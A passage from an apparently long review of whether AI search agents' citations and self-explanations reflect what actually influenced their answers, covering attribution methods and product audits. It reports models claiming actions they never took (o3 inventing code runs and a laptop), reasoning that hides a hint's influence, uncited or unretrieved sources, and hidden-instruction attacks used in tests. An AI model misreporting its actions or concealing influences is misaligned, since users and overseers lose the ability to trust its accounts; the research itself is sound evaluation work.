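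Counting only citations attached to the planted claim gave an effect of 11 to 20 points, though only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. So the control removed a counting error, but some post-rationalization remained. Wallat and colleagues' 55% comes from the same kind of passage, but it probably doesn't contain this error because they looked for citations of the same statement.

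It isn't clear why Khan and Bhuyan's rates are so much lower than 57%. The studies used different models, citation formats and rules for choosing the words to plant. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every case, whether or not the new answer repeated the planted words. But this can't explain most of the gap, because 60% to 74% of answers in their control runs contained the words, and dividing 14% by about two thirds gives only 21%.

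### Does learning to search improve citing?

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three agents trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning. Search-R1 and ReSearch were rewarded only for the outcome, while R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its search. None of the three was rewarded for citing the right passage.

Search-R1's attributable rate differed from the base model's by −1.2, +4.3, −0.9 and +1.3 points on the four question sets, in the order of the table. ReSearch's differed by +0.1, −1.6, −1.2 and +0.8. None of these differences was statistically significant. R-Search's rate was lower than the base model's on all four sets, but only the 3.0-point difference on RAGTruth was significant.

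The design had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. A fall of that size would halve the base model's rate on Natural Questions and HAGRID. Search-R1's result on Natural Questions is compatible with a fall of up to 6.9 points, so the study rules out a very large improvement there but not a smaller, useful one.

The agents also didn't search in this test. Khan and Bhuyan gave each model the same five passages, so that differences in what the agents found wouldn't affect the comparison. This control is sensible, but it put the agents in an unfamiliar situation. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. Its rates therefore come from the questions it answered. Agents that choose their own queries may cite differently, for example if they can link a fact to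 the search that returned it.

### What a moved citation proves

The citation's move to the cartoon summary shows that four matching words can be enough to make the model cite a passage, but it doesn't show that the first citation was false. The model may have read Ledger's name in passage 1, written the answer, and then chosen a citation by looking for similar words. In the first run, that method would have led it back to the passage it had used.

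The first citation would then be faithful by Wallat and colleagues' definition. Their third condition requires that the document affect the statement, but not that the model cite it for that reason. A model that always cites the closest match could produce many faithful citations by luck, since the passage an answer came from usually resembles the answer. Readers still couldn't rely on the model's citations to distinguish a passage it used from one that is merely similar to the answer.

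The second run has another possible interpretation. Once passage 4 contains "Heath Ledger plays the", a model told to answer only from the passages could reasonably treat that passage as a source. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but haven't checked by hand how many of their cases it might explain. They always planted the words at the end of a passage, so the position could also have had some influence.

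A citation that stays on the original passage is also weak evidence that the model used that passage. The original passage usually shares more than four words with the answer, so a model that cites by matching words would often still cite it. The true share of unfaithful citations could therefore be higher or lower than the attributable rate. To learn whether the answer depended on passage 1, an experimenter has to remove or change it.

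### How one model decides whether to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the computation behind citations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model one short document and a question, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and "What is the capital of Uganda?". The prompt told it to add "[1]" if the answer came from the document, and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation. In a second run, they replaced the document with an unrelated factual sentence of the same form.

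They measured the model's preference just after it had given the answer, by subtracting its score for a full stop from its score for an opening bracket, which would begin a citation. They then used activation patching between the two runs and calculated

score = (patched − unrelated) / (relevant − unrelated),

where each term is the preference for a citation in that run. A score of 1 means that the copied activations made the model as ready to cite as it was with the relevant document, and 0 means that they had no effect.

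The model seems to begin by matching names. In the first layer, it adds information to its representation of "Uganda" in the document, and this affects its representation of "Uganda" in the question. The question is worded identically in both runs, yet copying the activations between runs at just the question's "Uganda" was enough to restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model has marked Uganda as something the document mentions.

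Many components in layers 10 to 20 then contribute to the citing behaviour. Disrupting one of them removed over 60% of it, but restoring any single component typically brought back only 10% to 30%. Citing seems to depend on several signals together.

Van Dort and Heuss found that the model's representation of the answer wasn't among the most decisive influences on its citation of the document. It should have been one of the main influences if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from there. They suggest that the model may decide to cite through a separate process that runs alongside answering.

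Their results are less clear-cut than this suggests, because they also report a cluster of effects in the later layers at the end of the answer. Some effect there is unavoidable, since the model chooses its next token from the activations at the last position, but this effect makes the role of the answer harder to isolate.

A further experiment gives better evidence that a model's citations can change while its answers stay nearly the same. Van Dort and Heuss multiplied the output of the components that promote citations by 1.2. This restored over 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out and hardly changed its answers. But when they strengthened the components they had identified on HotpotQA, the share of correct answers rose from 55% to 64%, so at least some of these components also affect answers.

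Each prompt contained only one document, which limits what we can conclude. The model had to decide whether to cite it, but never had to choose among several passages. The unrelated sentences were about different things from the question, so the model could decide correctly just by matching names. A better test, similar to the document on Berlin's nightlife, would have been a sentence about Uganda that didn't give its capital. If the model cited that sentence too, it would be relying on the name alone.

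Matching names could also be part of using a document to answer. To take "Kampala" from the sentence, the model has to connect Uganda in the question with Uganda in the document. Van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produces its answer, so they can't tell how much answering and citing overlap. Their findings would help explain why a citation follows a few planted words, but that evidence comes from a different model with five passages to choose from.

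### Citations in deployed products

Audits of commercial products mostly check whether links work and whether the cited pages support the claims. None of the audits below tests whether a cited page affected the answer. But the share of correct citations sets an upper limit on the share of faithful ones, much as the fit between thoughts and queries limited the share of faithful stated reasons.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested deep-research products, which search many times and write a long report with citations. The researchers put 303 questions to each product in August 2025 and had GPT-5 judge whether the sources supported the statements. The middle column below gives the share of citations whose source supports the statement. The last column gives the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports.

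| Product | Correct citations | Relevant statements without support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |

These figures are rough. The judge's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with human labels, and the paper's text gives Gemini's share of correct citations as 40.3%. Perplexity's two figures are hard to reconcile, since more than half of its citations were correct but almost none of its relevant statements had support. The ranking also depends on the test. *DRACO* (2026) ranked Perplexity's product first overall, using tasks taken from requests to Perplexity and grading accuracy, depth and presentation as well as citations.

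*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, but in a research agent built for the study instead of the companies' products. For the commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic. The pages supported the specific claims much less often, from 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 scored 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49%.

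Support also fell as the agents searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, support dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They think the models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine.

Their way of counting may exaggerate these failures. Their program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the citation wasn't meant to support. If reports based on more searching contain longer uncited stretches, this rule would make their scores fall faster. The decline could still be real, but the 17% figure probably makes the failures look worse than they are.

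In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary web search in conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also sent 1,000 of the users' prompts to recent models from the same companies. Across these tests, 30% to 46% of all claims had support in the citation immediately after them. Other citations in the same response supported some of the rest. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, a further 14% to 53% of claims had support only in pages that the search had returned but the response didn't cite.

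Amani and colleagues worry that the models take information from these uncited pages without giving credit. The model may also have learned the claim in training. ChatGPT's searches returned about 43 pages per prompt, so a well-known fact would often appear in one of them even if the model didn't use that page.

When a system has several agents, evaluators also need to find out which one made an error. If one agent reads the pages and another writes the report from the first agent's notes, the second can cite a page it has never seen. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) therefore samples sentences from each agent's output in three open-source deep-research systems and calculates a separate error rate for each agent.

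Audits can sometimes show that a citation is unfaithful without an experiment, because the citation fails the first condition. In Amani and colleagues' data, about 5% of the pages that ChatGPT and Claude cited weren't among their search results, though a few of these may have come from elsewhere in the conversation.

Some cited pages may never have existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that 3.5% of the links from OpenAI's deep-research product didn't work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. For Google's product, which then ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was 13.3%. The archive is incomplete, so some of these links may have led to real pages that it never saved. A model could also garble the address of a page it did read.

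## How can the influence of a retrieved document be measured?

In the opera house run, passages 2 and 4 both gave the year. The simplest way to test whether either affected the answer is to remove one passage at a time, which researchers call leave-one-out ablation.

The model doesn't have to write a new answer each time. Anyone with access to its probabilities can feed it the original answer and calculate how likely it was to write those words. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the score for source i as

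LOOᵢ = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

where R is the response, Q the question, C all the retrieved text and sᵢ one piece of it, such as a passage or a sentence. Scoring n sources takes n + 1 passes through the model, one with everything in place and one for each removal.

Suppose that the model in the opera house run has these probabilities, which are invented for illustration.

| Supporting passages in the context | Probability of "2003" |
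|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| Passage 2 only | 0.97 |
| Passage 4 only | 0.97 |
| Both | 0.98 |

With plain probabilities instead of logarithms, passages 2 and 4 each have a leave-one-out score of 0.98 − 0.97 = 0.01. The two scores add up to 0.02, although the passages together raised the probability by 0.68. As with Suzy and Billy's bottle, removing either passage has little effect while the other remains.

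### Sharing the credit

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. To apply it here, the experimenter adds the passages to the context one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one adds when it arrives:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(earlier passages and i) − v(earlier passages)]

where v is the probability of the answer given those passages. If passage 2 arrives first, it raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.97, a gain of 0.67. If it arrives second, it adds only 0.01. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.34, and passage 4 also gets 0.34. Shapley values always add up to the difference between having every source and having none, a property that *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) uses to divide credit among whole search engines. Here they add up to 0.68, which leaves 0.30 to memory, assuming that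 none of the other passages helps.

Leave-one-out estimates what would have changed if the search engine had missed this one passage, which here is almost nothing. This is the number needed to decide whether passage 2 can be dropped. The Shapley value estimates the passage's share of the improvement over having neither passage, so it is more useful for finding out which sources the answer is based on.

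Leave-one-out can also give too much credit. Suppose an answer requires two passages, and its probability is 0.90 with both but 0.30 with only one or neither. Removing either passage lowers the probability by 0.60, so the leave-one-out scores add up to 1.20, twice the real improvement. The Shapley values are 0.30 each. Questions that need facts from two passages, like those in HotpotQA, can produce this pattern.

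Neither score can detect preemption. If the model copied the year from passage 2 whenever that passage was present, and used passage 4 only when passage 2 was missing, each passage would still get a Shapley value of 0.34.

The 0.30 for memory measures how well the model does without the passages, not what memory contributes when they are present. If an experimenter could remove memory too, and either passage alone still gave 0.97 and both together 0.98, memory's Shapley value would be only about 0.10, because either passage could supply nearly everything that memory does. The 0.30 could also be too low, because a model told to answer only from its documents may decline to give a year it remembers. The experimenter should therefore compare it with the result of a normal closed-book run.

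Calculating exact Shapley values requires testing every combination of sources, which for twenty passages means more than a million model calls. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) treats the exact calculation as practical only for small sets, such as six documents. For larger sets, researchers usually sample some of the orders at random or replace the language model with something that needs less computation. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) replaces it with a small model trained to predict the value of a set of sentences, and uses that model to compare Shapley values with leave-one-out. It concludes that leave-one-out is faster but less robust, since real search results often contain duplicated evidence.

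*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) reports that in an earlier experiment called CUE-R, copying a retrieved item word for word shifted the model's internal attribution but didn't change overall correctness. A passage's score therefore depends partly on what else the search engine returned.

### Fitting a simple model to random removals

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate the scores of many sources from a few dozen calls. Their method has three steps.

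1. Remove a random set of sources, keeping each with probability 1/2, and calculate the probability of the original response. Repeat this, typically 32 times.
2. Convert each probability p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the list of sources present:

predicted log-odds = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Each x is 1 if the source is present and 0 if it isn't, and the weight w is the source's score. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. It also explains why 32 removals can be enough for a context of 98 sentences. In theory, the number of removals needed grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources.

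Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini by removing the highest-scoring sources and measuring how much less likely the response became. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random removals. With 32 calls, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and text similarity on two question sets and one set of news summaries. Leave-one-out is by definition the best score for choosing a single source to remove, so ContextCite can only beat it when several sources are removed together.

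ContextCite was also tested on documents with hidden instructions, such as an order to mention a particular topic, so that the likely cause of the output was known. It gave the hidden text the highest score in 90%, 85% and 99% of cases in three sets of attacks, though two of the sets had only about twenty cases each. In one apparent failure, Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, not to the planted text. The model also refused that topic without the attack, so the method had probably found the real cause.

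The influence of a hidden instruction is easy to measure because nothing else in the context has the same effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to do worse when several sources contain the same information, as in the opera house example. The linear model, fitted to all four rows of the table without the LASSO penalty, predicts probabilities of 0.53 with neither passage, 0.92 with one and 0.99 with both, so it badly overstates how often the language model would answer 2003 with neither. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend leaving a few removals out of the fit and using them to test the linear model. Users should probably do this whenever a search returns several pages on the same point.

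### Cheaper approximations

AttriBoT speeds up leave-one-out on models with 70 and 72 billion parameters in three ways. The first is to reuse calculations for the text before the removed source, which made it about 1.6 times as fast in practice. The second is to remove whole paragraphs first, then test single sentences only in the paragraphs that matter. The third is to calculate the scores with a smaller model from the same family. On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. Combining these methods made the calculation more than 300 times as fast.

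The smaller model may be least reliable for the questions that interest us most, those the large model could answer from memory. Large models usually remember more facts than small ones, so a small model might depend on passage 2 for a year that the large model already knew. A high average correlation could hide this difference, and Liu and colleagues didn't report separate results for such questions.

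*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result. The method fades parts of the prompt out gradually instead of deleting them, and the proof assumes "stability", meaning that the complicated interactions between parts shrink quickly enough. The number of calls then grows in proportion to √log(1/ε) / ε, where ε is the error the user will accept, and doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. No method of the kind the paper considers can improve on this by more than a constant factor. However, each call takes more computation than an ordinary pass, and the experiments used only a 1-billion-parameter model on a small retrieval task. The method also approximates leave-one-out scores, so it would still score passages 2 and 4 near zero.

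### Reading attention and gradients

Some methods estimate a passage's influence without removing any text. Inside a language model, components called attention heads carry information from earlier words to each new word. A head's attention weights show how much it takes from each earlier word, so adding them up for each passage might indicate that passage's influence. Gradients measure how much the answer's probability would respond to a tiny change in the numbers that represent each word of the context. Computing them requires one backward pass through the model, which takes more computation than a forward pass.

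Averaged attention worked nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but badly for Phi-3-mini. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, thought this might be because some heads are much more informative than others. Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head:

scoreᵢ = sum over heads h of θ_h × (attention from the answer to source i in head h)

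AT2 fits the values of θ to predict the effects of random removals on 2,000 training examples, with 32 removals each. It then performed about as well as fitting a new linear model to many removals for every answer, and consistently better than averaged attention or gradients. The tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, for which the sources included the model's own reasoning text.

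| Method | Cost of scoring one answer with n sources |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 forward passes |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ forward passes |
| ContextCite | 32 forward passes in its main tests |
| Gradients | One backward pass |
| AT2 | Less than half the time of a forward pass, after about 64,000 passes of training |

Attention might help distinguish a passage the model used from one it could have used but didn't, when removal can't. If passages 2 and 4 both give the year and the model takes it from passage 2, its attention weights could differ between the two even though removing either has the same effect. But the tests of AT2 measured how well it predicts the effects of removing passages, so we don't know whether it can make this distinction.

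### When the altered context is unlike a real one

Removing a source can change the meaning of the text that remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. ContextCite usually removes about half of the context at random, so its scores measure how the model behaves with fragments that no search engine would return.

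The formulas also measure the probability of particular words. If the agent's answer were a full sentence about Jørn Utzon, removing a passage could make the model more likely to phrase the sentence differently or leave out the "ø" in his name. The score would then go up even if the model gave the year the same probability. Measuring only the probability of "2003" avoids this.

What the agent has already written can also hide a passage's influence. Suppose the last thought in the opera house run is "Utzon won the prize in 2003." If the experimenter removed both supporting passages, the model would still answer 2003 by copying it from the thought. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the same problem with "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence may get no sources, even if a document gave the year of birth, because it follows from the first. To measure the passages' influence,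 the experimenter has to let the model write its last thought again.

### Direct and total effects in a trajectory

The problem is larger for passages the agent read early. Passage 1 in the opera house run names Utzon but doesn't mention his prize. If the experimenter removes this passage from the finished run, the later query still contains his name and passage 2 still gives the year, so the answer hardly changes. But if passage 1 had been missing from the start, the agent might never have searched for Utzon.

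direct effect = P(2003 | finished run) − P(2003 | finished run without passage 1)

total effect = P(2003 | agent continues from the first search) − P(2003 | agent continues from there without passage 1)

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that a step can have almost no direct effect but a large total effect because it changed what the agent chose to do next. With invented numbers, the direct effect might be 0.98 − 0.98 = 0 and the total effect 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. All the methods above measure direct effects when researchers apply them to a finished run, so they would give passage 1 a score near zero even if the search for Utzon depended on it.

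A passage that mattered can also have a small total effect. If passage 1 is removed, the agent may search again, find another page about the building, and give the same answer. The experimenter should therefore record whether the next query changed, as well as whether the answer did.

To measure a total effect, the experimenter has to replay the run from a fixed point, as *Project Ariadne* does with thoughts. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses the same method to find the steps responsible for a failed run. For a retrieved document, the experimenter would edit what the search returned. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, writes the effect of an event e as

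ΔU(e) = U(τ) − U(τ with e deleted)

where U is how well the run τ turned out. The altered run may include a query that the agent didn't send the first time, so the experimenter needs a working search engine as well as a log. On the live web, its results may have changed since the original run. A fixed library of documents avoids this.

### Why one replay isn't enough

Chaduvula and colleagues suggest replaying an unaltered run with the same random seeds and tools to check whether the result is the same. If it isn't, a difference after removing passage 1 could be due to chance. Fixing the seed may not rule out chance, because once the original and altered runs contain different words, the same random numbers can lead to unrelated choices.

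The experimenter therefore has to run both versions repeatedly, and the number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. With 20 runs of each, a fall from 0.95 to 0.60 would be nearly three times its standard error, so it would probably be real. A fall from 0.98 to 0.97 would need about 2,000 runs of each to reach twice its standard error. Researchers can measure the direct effect without repeated runs by reading the probability from the model. They still need repeated runs to measure total effects, because those depend on which searches the agent chooses.

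*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) repeats runs in this way, reports confidence intervals, and estimates Shapley values for steps that work together. In a simulated agent with three steps, it estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two that mattered and about 0 for the one that didn't. The sum was 0.909, against a true value of 0.91. This shows the arithmetic works when the causes are known, though a simulation is much simpler than a search agent. Another approach is to have a judge model read the run and name the responsible step. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs, the best such methods picked the right step only about 14% of the time.

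### Do agents use their own past experience?

The largest study of this kind tested documents that agents had stored from earlier tasks. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, examined four systems that save past experience and retrieve it for similar tasks. The experience is either raw, meaning full trajectories from earlier successes, or condensed into short lessons drawn from them. The study covered 13 models, from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and nine environments, including web shopping, household tasks in a text game, mathematics and question answering.

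The researchers emptied the raw trajectories, shuffled their steps, or replaced them with trajectories from unrelated tasks. Emptying or replacing them made the agents much less successful on most tasks. Similar changes to the condensed lessons usually made little difference, even when the researchers replaced the words with strings of symbols. The pattern held for larger models too.

One of the four systems, ReasoningBank, stores only condensed lessons. Removing these lessons lowered success on all four types of web task, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols hardly lowered it and sometimes raised it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agents may have benefited from having a block of text there, whatever it contained. Testing removal alone would have suggested that the agent was using what the lessons said. The same could happen with a cited passage. Deleting passage 2 also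 shortens the context and leaves a gap in the numbering, so it would be better to replace it with an unrelated passage of similar length.

These results are success rates, which can miss changes in what the agents did. An agent might follow a different lesson and still finish the task, or a lesson might help on some tasks and hurt on others. The second seems to have happened. Zhao and colleagues collected cases where a ReasoningBank agent succeeded without the lessons and failed with them. Most of the Qwen3 models' failures in these cases came from lessons that distracted them from the goal, so those agents didn't ignore their lessons, even though the average effect was small.

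Neither kind of experience made much difference to Qwen3-32B on two sets of multi-hop questions. It answered 62% of 2WikiMultiHopQA correctly with its normal experience and 63% to 65% with altered versions. On MuSiQue, it answered 48% correctly with its normal experience and 43% to 47% with altered versions. Each set had only 100 questions, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues think the model already knew enough to answer. Past experience mostly shows an agent how to work and rarely contains the fact a new question asks for, so we can't infer from these results whether agents ignore the pages they retrieve to answer a question.

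### Testing "I relied on source 2"

This claim could mean that the agent needed passage 2, that passage 2 was enough for the answer, or that the model took the year from it. The invented numbers for the opera house example rule out the first meaning, because the agent still answers 2003 with a probability of 0.97 without passage 2. They support the second, because adding passage 2 alone raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.97, but they don't show whether the model took the year from that passage.

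To get closer to the third meaning, an experimenter could change the year to 1998 in passage 2 only, then in passage 4 only. If the agent answers 1998 after the change to passage 2 but keeps its original answer after the change to passage 4, it probably takes the year from passage 2. This evidence is still indirect, because the passages did not conflict about the year in the original run.

Removing passages can't test the claim if the model answers 2003 almost every time without either one, because every source will then score near zero.

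Removal also can't explain why the agent relied on passage 2 instead of a page it never saw. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) points out that an experimenter can't remove a document that the search engine didn't return, so its influence is unknown, not zero. The paper proposes giving every document in a pool a known chance of entering the context, so that experimenters can estimate the value of those that the search engine normally ranks too low.

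The agent's claim that it used passage 2 would be very hard to defend if replacing the passage with an unrelated one made no difference, with or without passage 4, and changing the year in passage 2 never changed the answer. A leave-one-out score of 0.01 is much weaker evidence against the claim. If several of the retrieved pages contain the same fact, we should expect a score that low even when the agent truthfully says it used passage 2.

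## Can the agent give a true account when asked afterwards?

Few users will remove a passage or rerun a search twenty times. Someone who wants to know why an agent looked up the architect of the Sydney Opera House will ask it, and the agent will nearly always have an answer. It could infer a likely reason from the text of its trajectory, or it could introspect, reporting something about its internal state when it sent the query.

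### What the agent can see

The agent can answer some questions by reading its trajectory. It can correctly report that it searched for the architect first, that passage 1 named Utzon, and that passages 2 and 4 gave the year. But the text doesn't show whether the agent would have answered 2003 without searching, or which passage it took the year from. If it says "I searched because I didn't know who the architect was", it may only be repeating the first thought in the trajectory, which would add no evidence.

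Another model could read the same text and give the same answers, but the agent may have one advantage. A language model's activations at each word depend only on the words up to that point, so when the agent rereads the whole run, it recreates almost exactly the internal state in which it chose to search. A model with different weights can't do this. Researchers disagree about whether a model can describe any of that state.

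The advantage disappears if the system has deleted part of the run. Some systems discard a model's thoughts once it has answered, and some discard search results to save space.

| What the agent says afterwards | With the whole run in its context | With only the question and the answer "2003 [2]" |
|---|---|---|
| "I searched for the architect first" | It can read this | It has to guess |
| "I searched because I didn't know the architect" | It can read that it wrote this at the time | It has to guess |
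| "I took the year from passage 2" | It can see that passages 2 and 4 both give the year | It can see only the "[2]" |

The agent's guesses would probably sound as confident as the rest of its account. A user can't tell from the answer how much of the run the agent still had access to.

### Actions that never happened

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a study of an OpenAI reasoning model. In the tests, o3 often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool to do so. When users questioned this, it defended the claim, in one case by saying that it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT. Transluce suggested that deleted reasoning might be part of the cause. When a user asks how the model got a result, the model no longer has access to the reasoning that produced it.

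Deleted reasoning can't fully explain false accounts, since a model could always reply "I don't know." Models learn from text written by people, and people who report a calculated figure have usually calculated it, so "I ran a script" is a likely continuation whether or not the model ran one.

Newer models also misdescribe their actions. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found that six frontier models sometimes refused a request in their final message after already making the requested tool call. Citations can also misdescribe a run. Amani and colleagues found citations to pages that no search had returned.

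A reader can catch these false accounts by checking them against the log, without knowing anything about the agent's internal state. For example, an agent might claim to have checked three newspapers when the log contains only one search.

### A good explanation of someone else's choice

The log is less useful when the agent explains a choice it did make. *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents find scientific papers that could inspire a new project. For 207 recent computer science papers, the researchers asked 184 lead authors which earlier work had advanced their project or could have done so, and why. Search agents then had to find that earlier work from the project's initial research question.

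Agents seemed to understand the papers they ranked highly. When an agent built on GPT-4.1 ranked a credited paper in its top 20, GPT-4.1 explained how the paper could help. In 76% of 219 cases, the explanation described the same connection as the author's. Kim and colleagues call this an upper estimate because GPT-4.1 also judged the matches.

The explanations have little to do with how the agent ranked the papers. To rank a paper, the agent asked GPT-4.1 for a whole number from 0 to 10 and told it to write nothing else. GPT-4.1 wrote the explanations later from the research question, the title and the abstract, without seeing the run. Any informed reader of the abstract might give similar explanations, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show why a paper entered the ranking. A useful test would be to have GPT-4.1 explain the papers that the authors considered and rejected.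 If it found equally convincing uses for those, its explanations couldn't account for the choice.

The agents also left out many of the credited papers. Of those that an ordinary search engine ranked in its top 100, the GPT-4.1 agent included 57% in its own top 20, and a deep-research agent built on o3 included 48%. The GPT-4.1 agent may never have found most of the papers it left out, although Kim and colleagues describe the agents as dropping papers they had found. The search engine's top 100 contained 70% of all credited papers, so the GPT-4.1 agent's 57% is about 40% of the total. That agent came across only 46% of all credited papers during its searches, so it seems to have kept most of the ones it found.

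This matters when a user asks an agent why it left a paper out. Often the true answer is that none of its searches returned the paper, which the agent can check in its log. In other runs, a search did return the paper. In one, the o3 agent's first search returned two credited papers, in first and fifth place, but its final ranking included neither. If a user asked why, the agent could no doubt find something wrong with both papers, but the log wouldn't show whether that was why it left them out.

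### When researchers plant the cause

Researchers can only test whether a model reports what influenced it if they know the influence in advance. Turpin and others (2023) created a known influence by giving models worked multiple-choice examples in which the first option was always correct. The models tended to choose the first option on new questions too, but their written reasoning didn't mention the pattern.

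Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic (2025) applied the idea to reasoning models. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favours option B. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average.

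Young repeated the experiment on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of the runs with a hint. The models acknowledged these hints far more often than the earlier figures suggest, at rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did.

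These rates depend on the scoring method. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 runs, the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points. For hints about what someone else believes, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance (kappa 0.06). Keyword searches are especially doubtful. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) counts a response as acknowledging the hint if it contains any of a list of terms that includes "note that" and "expert". A response could easily include one of these without admitting that the hint had any influence.

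Young also used keywords to compare the models' private reasoning with the answers they showed the user. About 87.5% of the reasoning mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. He concludes that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it, but these figures don't establish that. A final answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning, and "the professor says B, but let me check" counts as a mention even though it doesn't admit that the hint influenced the answer. Still, if the system deletes the reasoning, an agent asked about the hint on the next turn will usually find no mention of it in its earlier answer.

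In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), the experimenters insert a thought into the model's own reasoning that gives a reason to omit something the answer would normally include. One thought excludes Einstein because the model hates humans, and another because pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name. The paper reports that the inserted thoughts affected the answers and that the models didn't disclose this. The thought about misuse is the better test because companies train their models not to express hatred, and that training alone might keep a model from mentioning the other thought.

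A search result, like a hint, is text in the context that favours one answer. But the agent is supposed to use search results, so it has less reason to hide their influence, though it might still fail to mention them. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Most pages that an agent relies on are presumably more like the helpful hints.

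### People do this too

An agent can give a false reason without lying. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but they said they had chosen on quality and denied that position had mattered. In later experiments on "choice blindness", people chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had preferred the face they had just rejected.

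Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such cases give the reason that seems most plausible, without looking inward, which is why outside observers tend to suggest the same reasons. Researchers can use this comparison to test language models. If a model has direct access to its own states, it should describe itself better than an observer with the same evidence.

### Does a model know itself better than an observer could?

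Philosophers call that advantage privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger, which you feel directly but other people have to infer from what you say and do. It also describes an apparent case of introspection that turned out not to involve privileged access. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) found that a model could write a sentence and then correctly report its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Song and others showed that the report followed the sentence's style instead of the actual setting, so anyone who read an unusually wild sentence could have made the same guess.

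The best-known result in favour of privileged access comes from Binder and others (2024). They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second model on records of that behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did. The obvious explanation is that the first model can work out what it would do by partly doing it.

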